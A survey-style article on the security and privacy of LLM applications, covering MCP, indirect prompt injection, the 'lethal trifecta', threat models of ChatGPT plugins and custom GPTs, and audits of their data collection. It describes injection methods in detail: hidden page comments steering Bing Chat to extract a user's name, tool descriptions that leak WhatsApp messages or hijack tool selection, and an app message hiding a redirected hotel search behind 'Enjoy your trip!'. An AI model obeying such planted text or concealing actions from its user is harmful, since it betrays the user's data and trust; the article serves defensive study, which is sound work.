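# Security and Privacy of Applications Built on Large Language Models

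## What LLM applications are and why their security is studied separately

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. By itself, it can only produce text. An LLM application is the software around the model. It supplies instructions and data, keeps notes between conversations, and connects the model to tools, so that a person can use it to book a flight or summarize their email. Examples include Microsoft's Copilot, the coding assistants that programmers run on their own machines, and ChatGPT, which is also a platform because outside developers can add their own apps to it.

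Companies began connecting chatbots to search engines, mailboxes and outside services on a large scale in 2023. Security researchers then began asking who can make such an application act and who ends up with the data inside it. *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared the growth of LLM app stores with the early years of mobile app stores. OpenAI's store alone already held more than three million apps. The paper argued that researchers had concentrated on the models and left the ecosystem around them largely unstudied.

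### The parts of an application

A model reads one stretch of text at a time, called its context window, and anything meant to influence the answer must be in it. The developer's instructions on what the assistant is for and what it should refuse usually come first, followed by the user's request. The application may then add retrieved documents, which are texts fetched from the web or a file store because they look relevant, and memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations. The model receives all this as a single sequence.

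Tools are ordinary functions, such as searching the web or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Conventional code outside the model reads the request, runs the function and pastes the result into the context window. The model then writes either another request or an answer. An agent is an application that repeats this loop to finish a task.

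A third-party app packages tools from an outside developer. Depending on the platform and the year, it may be called a plugin, Action, extension, skill or connector. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) divides an app into a plain-language description, a schema that fixes the format of inputs and outputs, and the function that performs the task. The description matters for security because the model reads it when choosing among apps. This puts the outside developer's text in the context window alongside the application developer's instructions before the user types anything.

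Developers used to have to write a separate connector for each platform they wanted to attach a tool to. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for attaching tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits and over 950 servers in Claude's own directory.

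In MCP's vocabulary, the LLM application is the host, which creates clients that each connect to exactly one server. A server is a program, on the same machine or across the internet, that offers tools to call, data to read and prompt templates to reuse. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a simple text format that one program uses to call a function in another. In the July 2026 version, the protocol's maintainers made every request self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A call to a search tool, for example, carries the tool's name, the search term, the protocol version and the calling application's identity, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server has to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, it can return an identifier that the model passes back in later calls. The maintainers like this approach because the model can see the identifier and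 reason about it. This also puts the identifier in the same text as everything else the model reads.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the host responsible for security. Its architecture page assigns consent and authorisation to the host and says that a server should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The MCP specification treats descriptions of what a tool does as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But it also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", which leaves enforcement to the host's developers.

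The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that was already connected to a trusted WhatsApp server. Although the two servers had no link to each other, the malicious server's tool descriptions were enough to make the client leak the user's WhatsApp messages. To hide the attack, the server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it with the malicious one after its second use.

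### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user types "email John the annual report from my cloud drive". *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) traces almost the same request through a system with an email app and a cloud-drive app. The full sequence might go like this.

| Step | What happens | What enters the context window | Untrusted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session opens | Developer's instructions, descriptions of both apps, saved memory | Yes: outside developers wrote the descriptions, and memory may hold text from an old document |
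| 2 | The user types the request | The request | No |
| 3 | The model calls the drive app's search function | File names and previews | Yes: other people can share files with the user |
| 4 | The model opens the file to check it | The report's contents | Yes, if any of it came from outside |
| 5 | The model looks up John in the email app | Contact details, perhaps recent messages | Yes: anyone can send the user an email |
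| 6 | The model calls the email app's send function | A confirmation | Yes: an outside developer's code wrote it |

Only the second step brings in nothing but the user's own words. (An application can avoid the fourth by passing the file along without showing the model its contents.)

Now suppose that one of the messages in step 5 contains a line asking the assistant to send the payroll file to an outside address as well. Wu and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, in which an email contains instructions for the model to take sensitive documents from the user's drive. If the model follows the instruction, the attack succeeds without a stolen password or a bug in either app. Every other component works as intended, since the user is allowed to read the payroll file, the drive app is allowed to fetch it and the email app is allowed to send it.

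LLM applications can also expose private data when there is no attacker. Wu and colleagues imagine a user with a travel app and a symptom checker, both of which ask for "personal data". The phrase means different things in the two apps, so the model might give the travel company what the user told the symptom checker.

### Indirect prompt injection

The line in the email is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker places in content the application will read. Most early work on hostile prompts assumed that the person typing was the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named the attack and pointed out that when an application retrieves text from elsewhere, someone who never uses the application can steer it, making the person typing the victim.

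They tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. The assistant could read whatever page the user had open through a sidebar in the Edge browser, so they put instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display. In one session, the user asked about tomorrow's weather. The assistant answered, turned the conversation to the user's work, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under their real name. Later it pressed the user to follow a link containing a code based on that name, which could send the name to an attacker. The hidden text had told the assistant to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, but not how to do it. Another injection made the assistant announce a fake Amazon gift card. Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but accepted the same prompts when they were in a page.

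The other evidence is more mixed. Comments planted in a software package could influence the code that GitHub Copilot suggested, but the effect weakened considerably inside larger programs. The demonstrations most like today's agents ran only on a mock application that the researchers built, with prepared content and no access to real systems. In one, an email worm made the assistant forward it to everyone in the address book. In another, malicious instructions copied themselves into the assistant's memory and took effect again in a later session. Greshake and colleagues therefore showed in 2023 that a real search assistant could be manipulated, but showed only that the worm and the persistent infection were feasible in principle. They reported examples without success rates.

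### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, later described when such an attack can steal data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it out.

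The theft requires an assistant that reads hostile content, has access to private data, and can send data out. An assistant that reads hostile web pages but holds no private data has nothing to steal. One that reads private files and hostile email but can't send anything out may give its user a false summary, but it can't leak the files. A reviewer therefore learns little from testing each app separately. An email app and a drive app can each be secure alone, yet make theft possible once a user installs both.

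Sometimes a single connector has all three abilities. GitHub's MCP server could read both private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could open pull requests that others could see. Willison lists similar data thefts from more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors mostly fixed these flaws by blocking the channel that sent the data out. This fits the theory, because the fix removed one ability without making the model less likely to follow malicious instructions. It is hard to apply when users combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages, because no single vendor controls the combination. Channels are also easy to overlook, since even loading an image from a web address can send data out if the address contains the stolen text.

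The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent can cause other harm without leaking any data, such as refunding money to the wrong account after reading a malicious support ticket.

### Four ideas from older systems

Operating system designers faced the problem of mutually distrustful programs decades ago, and four ideas from their work recur throughout the research on LLM applications. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard. Security engineers call the guard a reference monitor. It checks each requested action against a policy before the action runs. In a browser, for example, a reference monitor decides whether a script from one site may read another site's data. In an LLM application, the natural place for a reference monitor is between the model's request and the tool that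 carries it out.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", and they were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. For example, when a phone's owner withdraws an app's permission to use the camera, the app's next attempt to use it should fail, even if earlier attempts succeeded. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) looks for such checks in three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checked the values in each call against a policy. An agent with permission to issue refunds could therefore issue one to any account the model named.

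Least privilege means giving each program and user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A phone app that needs one photograph can receive it through a picker without getting access to the rest of the album. Similarly, the request about the annual report would require permission only to read one file and write to one person. By contrast, the NSA notes that users gave GitHub's MCP server blanket access to act for them across both public and private repositories.

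The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts that must work correctly for security to hold. On a phone, it includes the core of the operating system but should exclude games, so that a fault in a game cannot expose a banking app. Designers try to keep the TCB small because people have to check all of it. For an LLM application, it is hard to decide whether the model belongs in the TCB. Wu and colleagues assume that the model itself is trustworthy but that attackers can still mislead it. Mellafe Zuvic places the model outside the TCB, as an "untrusted parser and planner", and trusts only the code around it.

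### A field of its own?

Although the ideas are fifty years old, Wu and colleagues, who borrow heavily from browsers and phones, give two reasons to study LLM applications separately. The first is that apps interact with each other and with the system in natural language. A programming interface accepts a limited set of inputs and can reject the rest, but nobody can list every sentence that means "send me the payroll file". The second is that the model automates steps that users do themselves in a conventional system, such as finding and attaching a file. It carries data between apps and fills in names or passport numbers from earlier conversations. Isolating each app completely would stop this, but the apps need some of that context to be useful.

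A third reason is how the model itself processes text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects data. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database cannot run the data as a command. David C argues that a model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and instructions and data are equally part of that text.

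Li and colleagues observe that a typical system alternates between planning and execution. The model picks a step, reads the result and picks the next. The sequence of actions therefore depends on what the apps return, so there is no finished program for a reviewer to inspect beforehand.

Sceptics reply that all this is an old problem with a known solution. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, makes this argument bluntly. The story behind it comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988) by Norm Hardy, an engineer who had worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user was not authorised to write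 to that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and being unable to show which one it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the debugging file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

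Much of this carries over. The sender of the hostile email has no access to the victim's drive, so they use the agent's access instead. Ordinary code can also stop some of these attacks, no matter how badly the model is misled. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, as a stand-in for a misled model's output. LangChain's default code carried out the request, but the same request failed when the code checked it against a list of verified accounts that the operator had written and the model could not change. In a further run, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, and all 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. The test was small and the payments were simulated, but the check involves no judgement that clever wording could influence.

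The parallel with confused-deputy attacks weakens when the victim is allowed to do what the attacker wants done. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines these attacks strictly. If R is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, a confused-deputy attack occurs when (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent accesses the resource for that user. For example, an employee who is not allowed to see the salary database asks an agent that has access to it, and the agent answers. Checking the employee's own permissions would prevent that attack, but not the one involving the payroll file, because that user is allowed to read the file and to send email. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains that the doubt in the classic case is about which principal the deputy serves, while here it is about what the principal intended.

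Saltzer and Schroeder saw that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A request that a model writes after reading forty emails has no single source. Capabilities might still work if something translated "email John the annual report" into permission to send one file to one recipient. But if the model does the translation after reading a hostile email, the attacker can influence the policy, and Mellafe Zuvic rightly calls such a design circular. David C concludes that an LLM is an "inherently confusable deputy" and that developers can only reduce the likelihood and damage of attacks. That conclusion fits open-ended requests, where nobody can list the permitted values in advance, but it is too pessimistic for payouts to a known list of accounts.

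Some evidence supports the view that the fault lies with the model, and that a model able to tell its user's wishes from a stranger's text would solve the problem. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average and the 15 flagship models in 19%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview never attempted it. The gap between the groups is large, though it is reported without a confidence interval and both groups contained outliers. A better model may also help where no fixed rule can, as with the medical details that were sent to the travel company.

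An average of 19% is still far too high for software that can move money, and developers cannot infer from a perfect score on one set of attacks how the model will perform against someone who adapts to it. Willison similarly argues that catching 95% of attacks, as some commercial filters promise, is a failing grade in web security. David C adds that training a model to prioritize instructions imposes a distinction that the technology inherently lacks.

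Part of the problem would remain even if no text could mislead the model. A booking app needs the traveller's name, date of birth and passport number. Once the model has correctly supplied them, the app's developer has them on its server and can keep or sell them.

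## ChatGPT plugins: threat modelling

In March 2023 OpenAI began letting outside developers extend ChatGPT with plugins. One from the travel site Kayak searched for flights, and others helped users shop, turned conversations into PDFs or managed web servers. By 6 June the plugin store held 268 plugins.

In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner made the first systematic study of an LLM platform with plugins. They worked out how plugin developers, users and OpenAI could attack one another, then searched the store for plugins already capable of such attacks. The final version of the paper appeared in October 2024, six months after the store closed.

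### How a plugin worked

A plugin's developer wrote two files, a manifest and an API specification. The manifest contained the plugin's name, its login method, a link to its legal terms and two descriptions, one for people browsing the store and one for the model. The API specification listed the plugin's endpoints, which were the addresses on the developer's server that ChatGPT could call, with a plain-English summary of each and the data it expected. For example, Kayak's specification had an endpoint for flight searches with a field for the flight's origin, and a note that the search would use an approximate origin if the user gave none.

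When a user enabled Kayak's plugin, ChatGPT copied the plugin's endpoints and the description written for the model into the context window. If the user then asked for a flight to Lisbon, the model chose Kayak based on that description and the flight search endpoint based on its summary. The request then worked like any other tool call, with Kayak's server running the search. ChatGPT could also send Kayak details that the user hadn't typed, such as their country and state.

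Developers ran plugins on their own servers. OpenAI could read the two files but not the program behind them, which the developer could change at any time. A plugin's public description also didn't have to match the one written for the model. Tira, an online beauty shop, told the public that it sold beauty products but told the model only that it sold products in Tira's marketplace, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries.

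OpenAI required plugins to encrypt their connections and ask for confirmation before changing a user's data, and it said it would remove any plugin that changed after review. But one person reviewed all the plugins, and Iqbal and colleagues found several in the store that broke OpenAI's rules. PlaylistAI asked users for payment, which OpenAI prohibited at the time. AI Agents put instructions for ChatGPT in its responses, which OpenAI also prohibited.

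### Threat modelling and attack trees

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could get it, preferably before anyone builds the system. One method is the attack tree, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier described in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the root, and each branch is a way of reaching it. The analyst keeps splitting the branches until each step is concrete enough to check.

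A malicious plugin developer who wants to take over a user's account with another service could send the user to a fake login page, abuse access that the user has already granted, or publish a copy of a plugin that the user trusts. The last attack works only if the copy gets into the store and the user installs it. Reliably preventing either step stops that attack, but the other two remain possible.

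Iqbal and colleagues began with attacks earlier researchers had found on the web, on phones and in smart homes. They kept the ones that someone on a plugin platform could carry out, and used attack trees to look for new ones. They did not assume that any party could trust another, so their taxonomy includes OpenAI as a possible attacker as well as a victim.

They then read the manifests and specifications of the 268 plugins and of a few that appeared later. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the suspicious function in ChatGPT. They revised the taxonomy whenever a trial revealed a new possibility or ruled one out. The work ran from 6 June to 31 July 2023. They considered submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review, but decided that the risk to real users was too great.

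### Who could harm whom

The taxonomy groups attacks by the two parties involved and then by the attacker's goal. The attacker is usually the plugin, but in a few cases it is the user or the platform.

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 | Ask for the login details of a server |
| | Take over the user's account elsewhere | 27 | Abuse access that the user has granted |
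| | Collect the user's data | 35 | Ask for the whole query when keywords would do |
| | Favour partner plugins | – | Recommend flights that suit a partner's hotel |
| | Manipulate the user | 37 | Show only the most profitable options |
| | Refuse service to the user | 2 | Ignore the command |
| | Overload a plugin (user attacks) | 1 | Send excessive requests |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the model's session | 6 | Put instructions in the description |
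| | Take a plugin's requests (platform attacks) | 1 | Invent the plugin's answer |
| | Steal a plugin's data (platform attacks) | – | Log everything it returns |
| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 | Return misleading answers |
| | Refuse service to the platform | – | Leave the server unresponsive |
| | Overload a plugin (platform attacks) | – | Send excessive requests |
| Plugin and plugin | Take another plugin's requests | 12 | Copy its name or its function |
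| | Take all requests on a topic | 14 | Claim the topic in the description |
| | Alter requests to another plugin | 2 | Return altered data that the other plugin will receive |

Each row of the table counts the plugins that were capable of that kind of harm. The researchers did not show that the developers intended harm. An honest developer's plugin could be counted because of bugs, careless design, or a platform that offered no safer way to do the job. For example, a plugin that manages someone's code on GitHub needs access to that code and could abuse that access. A plugin can count in several rows, so adding up the rows would not give the number of risky plugins.

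The attacks in the rows without a number may still have occurred. An outsider can't see whether a platform keeps the data that plugins return, or whether two developers exchange user records between their own servers.

### Plugins that asked for the keys to a server

The plugins AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug let users manage a remote machine by chatting. Both used SSH, the standard way to log in to a server from another computer. AutoInfra1 asked the user to add its public key to the server's list of accepted keys and then provide the server's address. ChatSSHPlug asked for the password or the user's private key.

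Either arrangement would let the developer log in and take full control of the machine. Even if the developer is honest, someone who broke into the developer's systems could do the same. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms support methods such as OAuth, which let users grant a service limited access without handing over a password. They did not propose banning the plugin, because users may well want one that can do this work.

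In another trial, they asked a plugin called PDF Exporter to save a conversation that contained login credentials. ChatGPT sent it the whole conversation, including the credentials. The privacy policy said that the plugin did not collect personal information, but nothing in the plugin's specification kept such information out.

### A plugin that changed the language of a session

The AMZPRO plugin helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. Its developer used the plugin description written for the model to tell ChatGPT to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled, it answered in English for the rest of the session, even though it never called the plugin. In the published example, the researchers asked in Urdu for a description of a shoe to sell on Amazon, and ChatGPT wrote one in English.

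The trial showed that a plugin's description could control a conversation in which the plugin was not used. The effect here, a reply in the wrong language, does little damage, and the developer probably wanted English listings without considering the user's other questions. Iqbal and colleagues argued that an attacker could use the same method to extract the user's conversation history. They did not test this, and a model that follows an instruction about language might still refuse one to leak data.

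### Squatting by name, function and topic

On the web, squatting means registering an address that people will mistake for someone else's. Iqbal and colleagues found that plugin developers could do something similar in three ways.

The simplest attack is to copy a plugin's name. The store listed two plugins called Upskillr, with the same code but different hosts. The original was evidently the one at upskillr.ai. The other, at bestviewsreviews.com, did not respond when the researchers tried it, so they could not tell whether its owner meant any harm.

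A developer can also describe a plugin so that it attracts requests meant for another service. Lexi Shopper, which recommended goods from Amazon, had the word "Amazon" in its description, and ChatGPT passed requests to it even when the user asked for no third-party service. In another trial, the researchers enabled both Tira and Jio, an outside company's plugin that sold goods from several shops, including Tira. When they said they wanted to shop at Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio.

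Expedia's developers claimed the whole topic of travel by writing in their plugin's description that ChatGPT "ALWAYS uses Expedia plugin" for "ANY user's travel-related queries". The researchers installed it beside the plugins of two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT used Expedia's plugin without asking which they preferred. This doesn't establish that the description caused the choice, because the paper reports no comparison with a neutral description, and the model might have picked such a well-known company anyway. It does show that a large, legitimate firm saw an advantage in writing advertising for the model, and that OpenAI's reviewer let it through.

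### Whose security?

Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. OpenAI directed them to a different form for faults in the model, such as invented answers, and they filled that in too. At least one plugin developer had told OpenAI about a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

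The two sides were partly talking about different things. AMZPRO's description and a second copy of Upskillr could harm users and rival developers, but nobody could use them to break into OpenAI's servers. Users and developers could not protect themselves from most of these harms, because OpenAI ran the store and decided what went into the context window.

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, examined 1,038 plugins between November 2023 and the store's last day, 9 April 2024. They could open the manifests of 368, although under OpenAI's rules users should not have been able to see some of the contents. For 173 plugins, they could get valid data from the developer's server without going through ChatGPT. Of those, 141 required no login, which may be harmless for a weather service. In 69 cases, the developer had given OpenAI a different name, description or legal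 link from the one that users saw. Some of these were probably out of date rather than deceptive.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but said that fixing the flaws was outside its scope. When Yan and colleagues checked again on the last day, they could still open 282 of the manifests. After the closure, 417 of the plugins were still available as custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that replaced plugins.

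### What other platforms could lend, and what they could not

Iqbal and colleagues thought that much of the remedy already existed, because phone and web platforms had had to deal with untrustworthy developers for years. They borrowed four methods from those platforms.

One proposed defence is for the platform to host each plugin's code and review every update, so that the developer can't change the program unseen. A second is a permission system like those on phones, which would limit the data and functions that each plugin can reach. Each plugin would also run in a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates it from the others, as browsers do with websites. Plugins would still need to work together, for instance to book a flight and then a hotel, so the proposal includes a defined protocol for passing information between sandboxes, modelled on the one that lets web pages from different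 sites exchange messages.

These methods would help with different findings. Hosting would stop a developer from swapping in malicious code after review, but it would not have prevented the problems with AMZPRO or Expedia, because OpenAI could already read the text that caused them. With sandboxing, the model would have read AMZPRO's description only while using the plugin, so the instruction to write in English would have applied only then. The paper proposes this design, and Roesner and others later built it in IsolateGPT.

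Sandboxing does not help the model choose between Expedia and Trip.com, because the model has to read both plugins' descriptions to choose. Iqbal and colleagues put this among the problems that natural language makes much harder than on older platforms. A plugin's description can be read too broadly or too narrowly, and the right reading may depend on what the user is doing at the time. "Reply in English" is a sensible instruction while the user works on an American product listing, but it can be a bad one once the user moves on to another task.

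Policies can also be ambiguous. The developer of a plugin called Magic had told ChatGPT that it did not need to ask for personal information such as the user's name or email address. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then asked it to arrange a trip. ChatGPT included these details in its request to Magic. This arguably complied with the instruction, since ChatGPT had not asked for them. A phone's permission system avoids this ambiguity when it controls access to the camera, because an app either can or can't use it. But there is no agreed definition of "personal information", and a platform, a developer and a user may each define it differently.

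### Custom GPTs and malicious users

OpenAI's custom GPTs let a developer combine instructions, uploaded files, web browsing, code execution and Actions, which connect to outside services much as plugins did. *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng et al., 2025) analyses them with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, whereas an analyst using STRIDE looks for where each type of threat could occur. The paper considers a malicious GPT with an innocent user, an innocent GPT with a malicious user, and the case in which both are malicious. It lists 26 attacks and confirms 19 of them fully or partly on the real system.

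In one attack, a GPT offered to find code on GitHub but fetched a page there that the attacker had chosen. The user saw only "Talking to github.com", which was true but didn't identify the page. Attacks by malicious users on innocent GPTs get much more attention here than in the 2023 taxonomy, where users could do little except overload a plugin. If a GPT could run code, any user could ask it to list the directory that held the developer's uploaded files, and then take them. Users could also obtain the developer's instructions. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites a five-month survey of the 10,000 most popular GPTs that found nearly 90% of their instructions exposed.

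Many of these attacks worked because the platform kept the developer's material and the user's in the same place. Tao and colleagues recommend separating the two. They also recommend showing users the full address of every request, much as a browser does, and letting them decide which actions a GPT may take in their other accounts, much as a phone does with app permissions.

### The shared conversation in 2026

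OpenAI launched another kind of third-party app in October 2025, with interactive panels inside the chat. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 122 of these apps in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026. All apps a user invokes in a conversation share its context, as plugins did in 2023.

Wang and colleagues built an app that finds tourist attractions and another that books hotels. The user asks the first for viewpoints near Tokyo and gets a genuine list. Meanwhile, the app calls sendFollowUpMessage, a function OpenAI provides so that apps can ask the model for help. The app uses it to add a message to the conversation saying that the user really needs to go to Osaka and that any hotel search should be there. The message also instructs the model to print only "Enjoy your trip!" so that the user doesn't get suspicious. When the user later asks for a hotel, ChatGPT searches in Osaka.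 The user will probably blame the hotel app, even though it did nothing wrong.

The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models the researchers tried in May 2026, although for one model they had to reword the message so that it read like the user correcting a mistake. A second version made ChatGPT call the hotel app immediately, before the user had asked for a hotel. The paper reports that each attack succeeded on each model, but not how often. The researchers wrote both apps themselves and never submitted them to the store, so they did not test whether a reviewer would catch the malicious one.

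Wang and colleagues found two undocumented settings that made the attack stronger. One gave the app's message the same priority as OpenAI's own instructions, and the other hid the message from the user. No published app they could inspect used either setting, and OpenAI could remove both without breaking any documented feature. They argue that removing sendFollowUpMessage itself would break a substantial share of apps, though by their own count only 75 of the 888 used it. A better argument for keeping it is that apps have other ways to reach the model. Instructions in a tool's description, which AMZPRO had used three years earlier to change the language, still influenced GPT 5.5 Thinking. Instructions in the structured data that a tool returned also reached the model, but it resisted every version they tried, so better training appears to have made that method ineffective.

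OpenAI also ruled their report out of scope, because its bug bounty programme treated prompt injection as an issue with the model's behaviour rather than a flaw in the platform.

### Which of the 2023 risks remain

OpenAI is using the word "plugin" again. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin is now a package of instructions and connected apps, and ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs.

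The current rules seem to address the problems found in the 2023 study. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid developers to steer the model towards their own plugin or to claim requests beyond its purpose, which would rule out Expedia's old description. They also ban copycats, the collection of passwords and other login secrets, and requests for a user's full conversation history, and they require developers to verify their identity. These are improvements on paper, but the 2023 store also had rules, and some of its plugins plainly broke them.

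OpenAI has partly adopted some of the proposed technical measures. According to its *Plugin UI changelog*, since June 2026 users can choose whether connected apps ask permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. OpenAI's security white paper says that the apps' interactive panels run in a sandbox that OpenAI controls. The sandbox protects the rest of the page from the panel's code, but it did not keep the message about Osaka out of the conversation. Permission prompts might not have stopped the attack either. Searching for a hotel changes nothing, so only a user who had chosen to approve every request would have seen a prompt. Developers can now host an app on OpenAI's service, though they don't have to.

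Squatting by function or topic remains possible wherever a model chooses tools by reading about them. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that a model connected through MCP sees only the server name, tool name, description and input format. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that the model cannot check any of this information. In one of its examples, a malicious tool's description says the model must call the tool after every other tool for a "security check", so the malicious tool receives all their results. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists cruder methods, such as filling a description with hundreds of search terms or calling a tool "recommended" or "most secure".

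A plugin store can find two identical copies of Upskillr with a simple comparison. It is much harder to decide whether a travel company has overstated what its plugin does, or asked for more of the traveller's details than a booking needs, and a reviewer has to repeat that judgement each time the developer rewrites the description.

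## Custom GPTs: measuring data collection

Iqbal and colleagues could read 268 plugins by hand, but nobody could do that for millions of custom GPTs and the Actions that connect them to outside services. Researchers who audit phone apps and websites automate the work. They download apps in bulk, list the data each one collects, and compare the list with the developer's privacy policy. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to custom GPTs.

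### Sorting the requests

OpenAI offered no way to download its catalogue of GPTs, so the researchers gathered links from a dozen outside lists and some from OpenAI's own store, then requested each GPT's manifest from OpenAI's servers. The May 2024 crawl found 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had an Action, though the share depends on the sample. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that 109 of 500 GPTs from the official store had third-party services.

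An Action's specification describes, in the developer's own words, each piece of data the Action requests. One developer asks for "the geographical location for the search", another for a city and state, and a third, in French, for the name of a municipality. The crawl contained 40,261 such descriptions. To sort them, Wu and colleagues started with the data types that Google requires Android developers to declare. Three people sorted 1,000 descriptions by hand and added a new type whenever none fitted.

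GPT-4o then sorted the remaining descriptions. For each one, the program retrieved the five most similar examples from the hand-sorted set and put them in the prompt. The model chose a broad category, such as personal information, and then a type within it, such as an email address. At first it put 35% of the descriptions under "other", so the researchers asked a second model to suggest new types and reviewed its suggestions themselves. They ended up with 145 types in 24 categories, and about 8% of descriptions still fit none of them.

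Three reviewers then checked the model's labels on 2,013 randomly chosen descriptions. The model chose the right category for 92.8% of them and the right type for 91.5%. Many of the errors came from descriptions that were empty or covered several kinds of data at once, which a person would also struggle to label.

### What the Actions requested

Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and about a fifth collected ten or more. Third-party Actions, which run on a different web domain from the GPT's own, collected 6.03% more on average than first-party ones. This gap is too small to give users much reason to trust first-party Actions more.

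Search queries were the most commonly requested data, collected by 46.5% of the GPTs that had Actions. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) found almost the same share in a separate sample, where 738 of the 1,568 GPTs that used external services collected users' queries. These queries can contain almost anything. In one test, a GPT called Healthy Chef was asked for a recipe. It sent the ingredients and dietary preferences to its recipe Action, and the whole query, including details about the user's health, to an advertising Action.

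Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs with Actions and collected keywords from the conversation. Because it was in so many GPTs, its developer could have tracked users across them, although the study presents no evidence that this happened.

OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and other login secrets, but 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions included one that did. Most of these collected an API key, a code that identifies a customer to an online service. Passwords appeared in 0.7%. A task manager called Cax TaskPal asked for a username and password and said it needed them for OAuth, a protocol designed to let users grant an app access without giving it their password.

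Wu and colleagues call the overall collection excessive, but a count of data types can't establish that, because apps need different amounts of data. A mortgage calculator needs the loan amount and the home's value, while a travel app needs more. Wei and Xue compared the personal data that GPTs requested with what their stated functions required, and found only eight GPTs that asked for more than they needed. They checked only four kinds of sensitive data, so eight is probably an undercount. The evidence so far includes striking cases of unnecessary collection, but no reliable estimate of how common it is.

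### Comparing requests with privacy policies

OpenAI required every Action to link to a privacy policy, and Wu and colleagues could download 94% of the policies. Their program split each policy into sentences and had a language model pick out those about data collection. The model then compared these sentences with each type of data the Action requested and gave one of five labels.

| Label | What the policy covers | What the Action requests |
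|---|---|---|
| Clear | A timestamp for each request | The end time of a search |
| Vague | Any data the user posts through the service | A script to produce |
| Omitted | Only a name and mailing address | An email address |
| Ambiguous | No personal data, but also "Your Personal data" | A shopping category |
| Incorrect | No personal information at all | The user's fitness level |

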